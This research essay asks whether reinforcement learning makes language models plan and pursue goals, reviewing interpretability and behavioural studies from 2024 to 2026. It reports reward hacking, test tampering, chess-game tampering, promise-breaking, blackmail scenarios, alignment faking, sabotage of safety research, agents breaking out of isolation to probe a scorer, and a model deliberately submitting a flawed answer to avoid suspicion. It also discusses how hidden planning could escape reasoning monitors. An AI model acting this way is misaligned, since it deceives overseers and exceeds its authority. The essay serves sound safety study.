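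Suppose a base model can pass a difficult programming test in two ways. It alters the test in about one of every 1,000 attempts and repairs the program in about one of every 100,000. With 512 attempts per RL step, it would alter the test about once every two steps and repair the program about once every 195. GRPO would probably make altering the test routine before many repairs had occurred. Once all 16 answers in every group passed that way, they would all earn the same reward, and nothing in training would favour the repair.

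## Do trained models search for plans internally?

A model may alter a programming test because RL has strengthened that habit, or because it compared several ways to pass and chose that one. Both kinds of model can pass equally often, so researchers can't tell them apart by their scores and have to examine what happens inside the network. Only the model that compares options is an optimizer in the mechanistic sense, and it is more likely than the other to find a new trick if the developers lock the test files.

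### What would count as search

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) says that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Search, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, also requires comparing at least two options.

Suppose a robot can take a short path through a gate that will be locked by the time it arrives, or a longer path that stays open. If the robot searches, its network should represent each path and its predicted result, such as being stuck at the gate. An experimenter could change that prediction to an open gate inside the network without changing the map and clock the robot sees. A robot that searches would then switch to the short path, whereas one that has only learned to take the long path in the evening would have no such prediction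 to change.

One of the two main tools researchers use is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, even though the model does no planning.

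The other tool is intervention, which means changing the hidden states and recording the effect on the output. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other. Hanna and Ameisen used patching to check earlier work that had treated successful probing as evidence of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a next sentence that introduced an animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt could often predict which of four animals would appear. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced the state at that point with the state from a story that had led to a different animal, the other animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. So most of the information the probe detected did not determine which animal appeared.

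### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised the second line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end. But at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. (A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to go with one concept.)

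When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme also changed to suit "habit", replacing a comparison that suited "rabbit". The researchers also injected features for words that the poem did not call for. In a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time, even when it didn't rhyme.

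This is evidence that the model represents candidate words in advance and that its choice depends on them. It doesn't show that the model predicts how each line would turn out and picks the better one. The model might choose "rabbit" simply because the carrot and the rhyme both make it likely. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, though their method may have missed some.

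Other models often seem to rhyme without planning this far ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of open models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe one token later. Ma and Rui then replaced the model's internal state at the line break with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme. This made Gemma-3-27B use the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. Five attention heads, which move information between positions, accounted for most of the effect. The replacement had almost no effect on any other model they tested, and these models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

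Hanna and Ameisen traced how this works in the larger Qwen-3 models. The model starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that represent the approaching line break cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it needs to rhyme. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) draw a more generous conclusion in *What's the plan?*, reporting implicit planning in all 23 open models they tested, including some with only a billion weights. This planning takes place in the hidden states, not in the written text. To change a rhyme, they took the average hidden state at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single position in a new couplet. In one example, this changed "Soaring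 above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

In most of the models, the method worked well only at the last word of the first line. Changing the state there may mainly change which word the model tries to rhyme with, so the new rhyme is weak evidence of planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, which is better evidence. To check whether those words set up the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the remaining text required a rhyme.

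Hanna and Ameisen got a mostly negative result from a different test. They steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme and checked whether the line the model then wrote led to that rhyme better than its original line did. The steered model was about equally likely to reach the new rhyme from either line. However, the steering stayed on while the model chose the last word, which may have hidden a weak effect of the earlier words. The two results are compatible if models prepare for their rhymes a little.

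Planning is easier to demonstrate over shorter stretches of text. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Small Qwen-3 models almost always write "a", while the one with 14 billion weights usually writes "an" when it should. Features for the planned word are active before the article appears. Turning them off made "an" less likely in cases the model had gotten right, and making them five times as strong made it more likely in cases the model had gotten wrong.

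The planned word seems to affect the article through other features, because the intervention had much less effect when Hanna and Ameisen froze the rest of the network's features. The larger models also choose "is" over "are" when they calculate that one dog will be left, which is hard to explain by saying that they treat "an accountant" as a single unit. Smaller models can do the same arithmetic and still write "there are 1 dog". So the larger models work backwards from a word they have not yet written, but there is no sign that they compare alternatives.

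These mechanisms also appear to be separate. The one for articles differs from the one for couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in one Gemma model contribute little when it answers questions. If models of this size had the general-purpose search that Wentworth proposed, the same parts should appear in each task. Still, planting "green" in a poem resembles replacing a goal on a tiny scale, since the rest of the line adapts to the new target.

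### Networks trained on narrow tasks

Researchers have found stronger evidence of internal optimization in networks trained for a single task. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) mentions an early case from von Oswald and colleagues (2023), who trained small transformers on regression problems. Each prompt gave pairs of inputs and outputs, and the network had to predict the output for a new input. The networks behaved much as if they were running gradient descent, the usual method for training a network, on the examples in the prompt.

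Simple arithmetic shows how a network can do this. Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the rule has the form y = wx. For the loss ½Σ(wx − y)², one step of gradient descent from w = 0 gives

w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ = η(1·2 + 2·4) = 10η,

where η is the size of the step. With η = 0.2, w is 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. A simplified attention layer can compute the same number without ever representing w. It multiplies the new input by each old input, which gives 3 and 6, uses these products to weight the old outputs, and gets 0.2 × (3·2 + 6·4) = 6.

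Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers. By their definition, training on prediction alone can produce something like an optimizer inside a network, but one whose objective is only to fit the examples in the prompt. Jenner and colleagues point out that researchers had trained such networks specially, on tasks that a single simple algorithm can solve.

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. They removed the search program and studied only the network, a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They kept 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to solve those.

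In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that mattered a lot to Leela but hardly at all to the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing its internal state for one square at a time with the state from the altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest reduction in each puzzle from a square not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration averaged only 0.55.

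One attention head in Leela often carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues cut only that connection, one number among about 1.5 million similar ones. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. A probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

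The experiments show that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They don't test whether it compares several lines of play, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

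A network that looks ahead may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally and is overridden. The paper concludes that look-ahead works normally but learned priors override it. A network can therefore be an optimizer in the mechanistic sense but a poor one in the behavioural sense.

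Leela's look-ahead may also come partly from how its programmers trained it. In systems of this kind, the network learns from games in which the search program chose the moves, so it has an example of search to imitate. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban through RL alone, with no search program and no model of the game's rules. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

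Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. The smallest probes had 160 parameters and received only the network's activity for that one square, so they could hardly have computed a route themselves. They performed far better than probes given the board itself. Their combined predictions for the whole grid formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

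The planned paths changed as the agent computed. In one level, the agent first planned an obvious route for a box, then dropped it as unworkable and formed a longer one. Plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several parts developing at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a known method. By altering the plan inside the network, they could make the agent carry out a different one. During training, such plans emerged at the same time as the agent's ability to perform better with extra computing time.

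This comes closest to meeting the full standard, although the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples. It supports the argument that enough RL on outcomes can build a searcher from almost any starting point. It is little evidence of whether a text predictor is close to being a searcher, because the agent began with random weights and had never seen any text. Every level also had the same rules and goal, unlike the varied tasks that developers train language models on.

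The Sokoban agent also has a loop that a language model lacks when it computes a token. The agent runs its layers three times before every move and carries the result over to the next move. Leela has no such loop but still looks ahead, so a network with a fixed number of layers can do at least some lookahead.

### Search in written reasoning

A language model can also search in the text it writes. A model choosing a courier might write that the first would deliver on Tuesday and the second on Friday, conclude that Tuesday is better, and book the first. The text then contains the candidates, their predicted consequences and the comparison. Maar and colleagues call this explicit planning.

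Researchers can intervene on written reasoning by editing it, for example by swapping the two days and letting the model continue. If the model then books the second courier instead of the first, the written prediction influenced its choice. Otherwise, the decision came from somewhere else, and the reasoning may have been only a justification. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened. When researchers biased models towards wrong answers, the models often wrote explanations that rationalized those answers.

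Whether a model that searches only in its text is an optimizer depends on what we count as part of the system. The network may not search while computing a single token, but the network together with the text it writes and rereads does, much as a person who can multiply large numbers only on paper still multiplies them. For someone dealing with the whole system, it makes more sense to include the text, because the whole system chooses the actions. By that standard, a model that reliably searches this way is an optimizer in the mechanistic sense, provided that its choices depend on what it writes and that it represents its objective explicitly.

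A model's objective may be harder to find than its search for plans. A model can list three plans with their likely results and then write only that the second is best, without stating how it judged them. Researchers could infer the standard it used by editing the predicted results one at a time. If the model drops a plan when the predicted cost doubles but keeps it when the prediction includes someone getting hurt, that is better evidence of its objective than a stated aim to be helpful.

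Still, people can read, edit and monitor a search that a model writes out far more easily than one in its hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have read models' reasoning and caught them working towards secret goals, and that planning in the hidden states could escape this monitoring. They found little complex planning in the hidden states of the Qwen-3 models, but the planning they did find grew with model size, and the largest model in their internal analysis had only 14 billion weights.

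### Watching a model become an agent

Jozdien's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* ends with a list of research ideas, including deliberately turning a large language model into an agent with RL and observing how its internals change. He thought this would be especially useful if people could interpret the changes well enough to detect the same thing happening in other generative models.

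Hanna and Ameisen suggest that RL may put more pressure on a model to plan than pretraining does. In pretraining, the text corrects the model's mistakes, for example by supplying "an" after the model wrongly predicts "a", whereas in RL the model has to continue from its own mistakes. They did not test this idea.

The planning studies compare base models with instruction-tuned versions. Maar and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned versions generally scored higher on measures of planning, and they suggest that training after pretraining may strengthen planning. But these versions also rhymed better, and the planning measures correlate with rhyming ability. Hanna and Ameisen compared only performance on their simple tasks, and the results were mixed. The base models were slightly better at choosing "an", while the instruction-tuned ones were much better at choosing "is" after a subtraction.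 They attribute the difference mainly to the kind of text each had learned from.

Instruction tuning can combine several kinds of training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of RL. The decisive comparison would be to examine the same language model for internal search before, during and after RL on long tasks, and this evidence doesn't include it.

A study of this kind could use tasks where the right choice depends on a later event, such as whether a supplier will run out of stock. Researchers would find the model's internal prediction of that event, change it without changing the text, and count how often the model's choice changed. They would repeat this on copies of the model saved throughout RL. These invented results show what they might learn:

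| Choices that change before RL | Choices that change after RL | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | The base model already searched, and any change in its goals is a change of target |
| 3% | 45% | RL built the search |
| 3% | 4% | The model relies on habits or on written reasoning |

The first pattern would support Jozdien's suggestion most strongly, especially if the model's behaviour changed a lot while the figure barely moved. The second would be consistent with RL taking a long time to build an optimizer. The third would be weaker evidence, because the researchers might have looked for the prediction in the wrong place.

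RL may change how the network represents an event, so a probe trained on the base model could fail on later copies even if the search still works. The researchers should train new probes for each copy and rely mainly on interventions. They should also give every copy the same partly finished transcripts. Otherwise, a base model that rarely gets far enough to face the choice would appear not to plan.

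A base model may search for plans that serve the goals of whichever character it portrays, so detecting search would not be enough to identify an agent with goals of its own. Researchers would also have to find the goal of the search and check whether RL had fixed that goal across unrelated prompts. If it had, the copies of the model saved just before the goal became fixed would be the best place to look for Jozdien's buffer zone.

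## Do models trained with reinforcement learning pursue outcomes more than others do?

If RL gives a model a fixed goal, that goal should eventually show in the model's behaviour, even if nobody can find it inside the network. A model that pursues outcomes more than others do should put more effort into its tasks and get around more obstacles, even when that means breaking rules. This is hard to test mainly because RL also makes models more capable. A model with less RL may keep to the rules only because it can't find a way to break them.

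### Comparisons between finished models

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to beat a strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason with outcome-based RL, often tampered with the game instead of playing it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

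GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated when given the hint, so a lack of ability doesn't fully explain why they normally didn't. But a better reasoner may not need the hint, since it can work out for itself that it is going to lose. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also been through RL from human feedback, so the study compares models with different kinds and amounts of RL and includes no model without any RL.

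*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models like o1 pursue instrumental goals more often than models trained with RL from human feedback. Instrumental goals are things such as money, access or continued operation, which help with almost any objective. The paper's benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks on topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. In one task, the model is organizing a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. Another model then judges whether the answer contains deceptive plans. The models compared differed in much more than their RL, however, so this design can't isolate RL's effect.

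Differences between developers' models can be large. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) ran ten models as agents in seven tasks and counted how often they took an instrumental step, such as getting around a blocked path. Two Gemini models did so in 57 of 336 runs (17 per cent), and the other eight models in 29 of 1,344 (2 per cent). The paper warns against treating this gap as a general fact about model families, but the gap shows how easily someone comparing two finished models could mistake a difference between developers for an effect of RL.

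### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to take ability out of the comparison. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has towards a goal it has been given:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average score, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R_c is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. They estimate those abilities by giving the model each part of the task separately.

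In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement is typically off by a tenth of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2 cm. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, and the model's towers would average 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it could. Goal-directedness is the fraction of that 2 cm improvement the model achieves, so it scores 0.5 if its towers average 16 cm, and a less capable model can still score 1 if it uses its full ability.

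Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still didn't use its abilities fully.

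The results show that a model can identify what would improve its work and still not do it. However, they provide little evidence about RL, because Everitt and colleagues had to leave out reasoning models, which had the most outcome-based RL. Those models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Everitt and colleagues also note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. If so, RL could have taught the models to stop early, and a model that pursued short, acceptable answers very effectively would appear to make little effort in this test.

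Getting distracted is another sign that a model pursues outcomes only weakly. The agent studied in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) coped well with changes to its environment that left the task equally difficult. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour, and a planner with a firmly fixed objective should ignore such cues.

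### One model at several stages

A comparison within a single model avoids most of these problems. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave InstrumentalEval to 16 saved copies of the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3. The copies run from the end of supervised fine-tuning, through direct preference optimization, to the end of outcome-based RL.

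| Stage of training | Instrumental answers out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 (25%) |
| After preference training | 29 (38%) |
| RL, step 200 | 35 (46%) |
| RL, step 800 | 17 (22%) |
| End of RL | 9 (12%) |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as a rise early in RL followed by a fall, but the fall is much clearer than the rise. Most of the increase came from preference training, before RL started. The count was 26 at step 175 and 29 at step 275, so the peak at step 200 may be noise. The two models that judged the answers also agreed on only 55 per cent of them at step 200, compared with 88 per cent at the end of RL. In the 32-billion-weight version, the share of instrumental answers fell from 36 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 22 per cent after RL.

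A long run of RL did not make OLMo 3 more inclined to write about deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. This is weak evidence against the idea that any RL on outcomes strengthens instrumental goals. RL rewarded the model for correct answers to problems such as those in mathematics and programming, where acquiring resources doesn't help. The benchmark also measures what a model writes in reply to a story, not what it does with tools. Alparslan and colleagues limited every response to 1,024 tokens, so if RL taught the model to reason for longer, some responses from later in training may have ended before the model reached a plan.

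The wording of the prompt can matter more than the stage of training. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) compared base, instruction-trained and reasoning versions of Qwen3, adding a short text to each prompt that either encouraged or discouraged instrumental behaviour. For the instruction-trained model with 30 billion weights, the choice of text changed the rate of instrumental answers by 79 percentage points. The change was 35 points for the base model of the same size, partly because it often gave instrumental answers despite the discouraging text. With that text, the instruction-trained and reasoning models both gave instrumental answers less than 5 per cent of the time. If a model's own objective required resources or survival, a prompt should be less effective at stopping the model from pursuing them, unless the model was hiding the objective.

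*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) proposes a way to predict what RL will do to a behaviour. It borrows the replicator equation from population genetics, in which a trait spreads faster if it is already common or has a large advantage. If a behaviour appears in a share π of the model's answers and has an average advantage Ā, each batch of RL changes the share by about

κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. With κη = 0.01 and an advantage of 2, a behaviour found in 10 per cent of answers gains 0.2 percentage points per batch. One found in 0.1 per cent gains only 0.002. The developers fitted the constant on a single run, estimated the other two quantities before RL began, and compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 runs.

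Over many batches, this equation multiplies each behaviour's share by an exponential that grows with its reward, as the formula of Korbak and colleagues does. If the predictions hold up elsewhere, they support the view that RL mainly reweights behaviours the model already had. The equation cannot account for new behaviours, because a share of zero stays at zero. It also suggests why instrumental answers need not become more common in RL on mathematics, where they have no advantage. Cheating on a badly written test does have a large advantage, so the equation predicts that it will become more common.

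### When the reward seems to change

A habit and a goal produce the same behaviour until the model learns that the reward has changed, much as the delivery robot's habits worked until its destination moved. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made a similar change for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, by altering what it believed about its grader, the process that scores its outputs.

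Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents claimed that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents claimed the reverse. The documents covered both preferences because a model that had read only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. They never described how an AI model behaves, so the model could not simply imitate a described behavior. The researchers call the model reward-seeking if each copy writes in the style it believes its grader prefers.

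They applied the method to four stages of an RL run that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more at later stages, but its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less. This difference makes it less likely that the later versions had merely become better at using what they read.

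In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. This time the documents set OpenAI's leadership against the grader over whether finishing the task mattered more than honesty. The percentages show how often the model broke its promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log odds |
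|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Late in RL, the model broke the promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Documents stating that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from lying. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that RL can strengthen the pursuit of an outcome. A model with only a fixed habit of finishing tasks would not have changed its behavior so readily when its belief about the grader changed. But the evidence comes from one run of one model, with no base model for comparison, since even the early version had been through some RL. The outcome was also approval on a short task, and the experiment doesn't show that the model would carry a plan from one task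 to the next. A defender of the predictor view can say that RL has selected a character who is anxious to pass tests, because such a person would also change tactics on hearing that the examiner had changed the rules.

A simpler measure shows less of a trend. Højmark and colleagues also gave the model tests that revealed what the grader rewarded. In one transcript, the user asks for an odd number, a note in the prompt shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the model gives an even number. In tests meant to detect reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 they compared took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts.

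OpenAI has reported that o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight over part of its capabilities training, in games as well as in tests of ability and alignment. A blog post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, disputes what OpenAI's transcripts show. One transcript is an answer to a question from a set that tests what models know about their own situation, so some thought about being tested is unsurprising. The post also quotes OpenAI's finding that successful reward hacking stayed very low over the same part of training, so the increase in thinking about the grader did not lead to much cheating.

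Later training can also reverse some of the change. In *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released version of o3 scored lower than the two versions saved before safety training. The experiment doesn't show whether safety training removed the tendency or taught the model to express it less.

### What reward hacking spreads to

Outcome-based RL encourages reward hacking because the checker measures so little of what the model does. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a checker gives the same score to many different behaviours. For example, a valid proof and an invented argument can both end in the right number. If the invented argument is easier to produce, the reward gives the model no incentive to write the proof instead.

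*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that reward hacking learned in a small number puzzle carried over to more realistic programming tasks, so a model doesn't always learn a trick that it uses only where it works. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. This training also made the model more sensitive to the grader's supposed taste in code. The difference that the documents made, averaged over the conflicts involving the grader, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a similar experiment with Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Neither set of documents mentioned the tricks that the models had learned.

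Models that learn to hack rewards can also start to misbehave in ways that have nothing to do with tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used RL to train models on programming tasks that allowed cheating. Models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, pretend to share their developers' aims and sabotage research on AI safety. The most reliable remedy the researchers tried was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes cheating as acceptable. Models trained this way still learned to cheat, but mostly did not develop the other behaviours.

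Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Jose is the Jozdien of the 2022 post. They took 103 programming problems and changed the tests so that a correct program would fail them. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the program. The prompt included hints about both methods. After 24 steps of RL, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

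Jose and Stastny then looked for misconduct in unrelated settings. In one, a model working as a trading assistant could get the firm to give it more to do by inventing a compliance violation by a human colleague. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the firm from installing a system that monitors AI models. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall than models that hadn't. But when the training prompt said that cheating was "considered aligned behavior in this case", the models cheated just as much and behaved about as well elsewhere as the models that didn't cheat.

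A pure optimizer of reward should not react to the prompt in this way. The same tricks earned the same reward with either prompt, so both sets of models had equal reason to learn that reward is what counts. The wording changed only what cheating implied about the model. The tests also measured, among other things, whether the models would help a stranger with a harmful request, which an optimizer of reward would have no reason to do when it earns nothing. The results fit a change of character better, as the persona selection model would predict. They also help fill a gap in the earlier evidence for that view, because this experiment used RL, while the one with insecure code used written examples.

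A team at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in a replication with different models. Anthropic has found that the effect sometimes weakens with longer training. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) argue that such interventions can make misconduct depend on some feature of the context, so that a test without that feature misses it. The model would then have learned to misbehave only when a prompt resembles the one from training.

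The main experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* is also evidence against a simple version of the character view. Before RL, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find faults in tests. The model came to approve of cheating and defended it in debate. If what cheating implied about the model's character depended on its stated opinion of cheating, these documents should have worked as well as the prompt. Yet after RL, the model behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Average misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five without. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed to break a link between cheating and wickedness that the model had learned in pretraining, and may have strengthened it.

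The change of character and the pursuit of reward may also occur together. A character who cheats may care a great deal about the score, as gpt-oss-120b's greater sensitivity to the grader suggests. Running the test of Højmark and colleagues on models trained with an inoculation prompt would help clarify this. If those models followed the grader as closely as other cheating models, RL would have strengthened a drive for reward regardless of its effect on the rest of the character. If they followed it no more than models that never cheated, the drive would seem to depend on the character that the prompt implied.

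### Incidents in 2026

The experiments mostly used short tasks. During a test of cyber skills in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation, which found that agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated and worked together. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

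In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do.

Such cases show that systems trained with RL can pursue something past serious obstacles outside a toy problem. The agents at Hugging Face got through barriers that their developers had expected to hold, so the group was an optimizing system in the behavioural sense, at least during that episode. It is harder to say what they were optimizing for. A system aiming for a high score would naturally learn how the scorer works, but so might a curious security researcher, and the agents had been told to behave like attackers as part of a test. Similarly, a model that exceeds its authority may do so to finish its task, or it may just have lost track of the limits.

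The incidents also don't show that RL was responsible, because nobody put a base model in the same position. That comparison would be hard to make fair, since a base model would probably fail the test long before it had a chance to break out. A better comparison would be with a model that had learned equally strong cyber skills from written examples. If that model stayed within the limits set for it and the RL-trained model did not, the difference could not be due to ability. Without such a comparison, the incidents are stronger evidence of how dangerous the finished systems are than of what made them dangerous.

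### Why cheating is not more common

Reward hacking has been fairly rare, given that RL should in theory find any trick that earns more reward than honest work. OpenAI saw little successful hacking in the part of o3's training where reasoning about graders increased. Some of the models that Jose and Stastny trained never learned to cheat, even though the prompt hinted at how to do it and honest work could not pass the tests. Many ordinary failures also look like the opposite of ruthlessly pursuing an outcome, such as the single measurements Everitt and colleagues saw, or the scattered errors that give models a high error-incoherence.

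Cheating may be rare during training partly because RL reinforces only what a model tries, and a model may never try an exploit that would work. Developers also fix the loopholes they find, and honest work is often the easier way to get the reward. Rare cheating doesn't show that a model isn't disposed to cheat, because it may have had few chances. But it is evidence against the view that a small amount of RL makes a model look for exploits everywhere.

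More capable models notice more opportunities to cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model that had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in the same setup. They also cite a case in which one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in an imperfect solution because a perfect score might have looked suspicious. Without a comparison, we can't tell from these cases whether the models have a stronger drive than earlier ones or are just better able to act on the same drive. But a simple habit of doing whatever scores highest would not have led the Mythos model to give up part of its score to avoid being caught.
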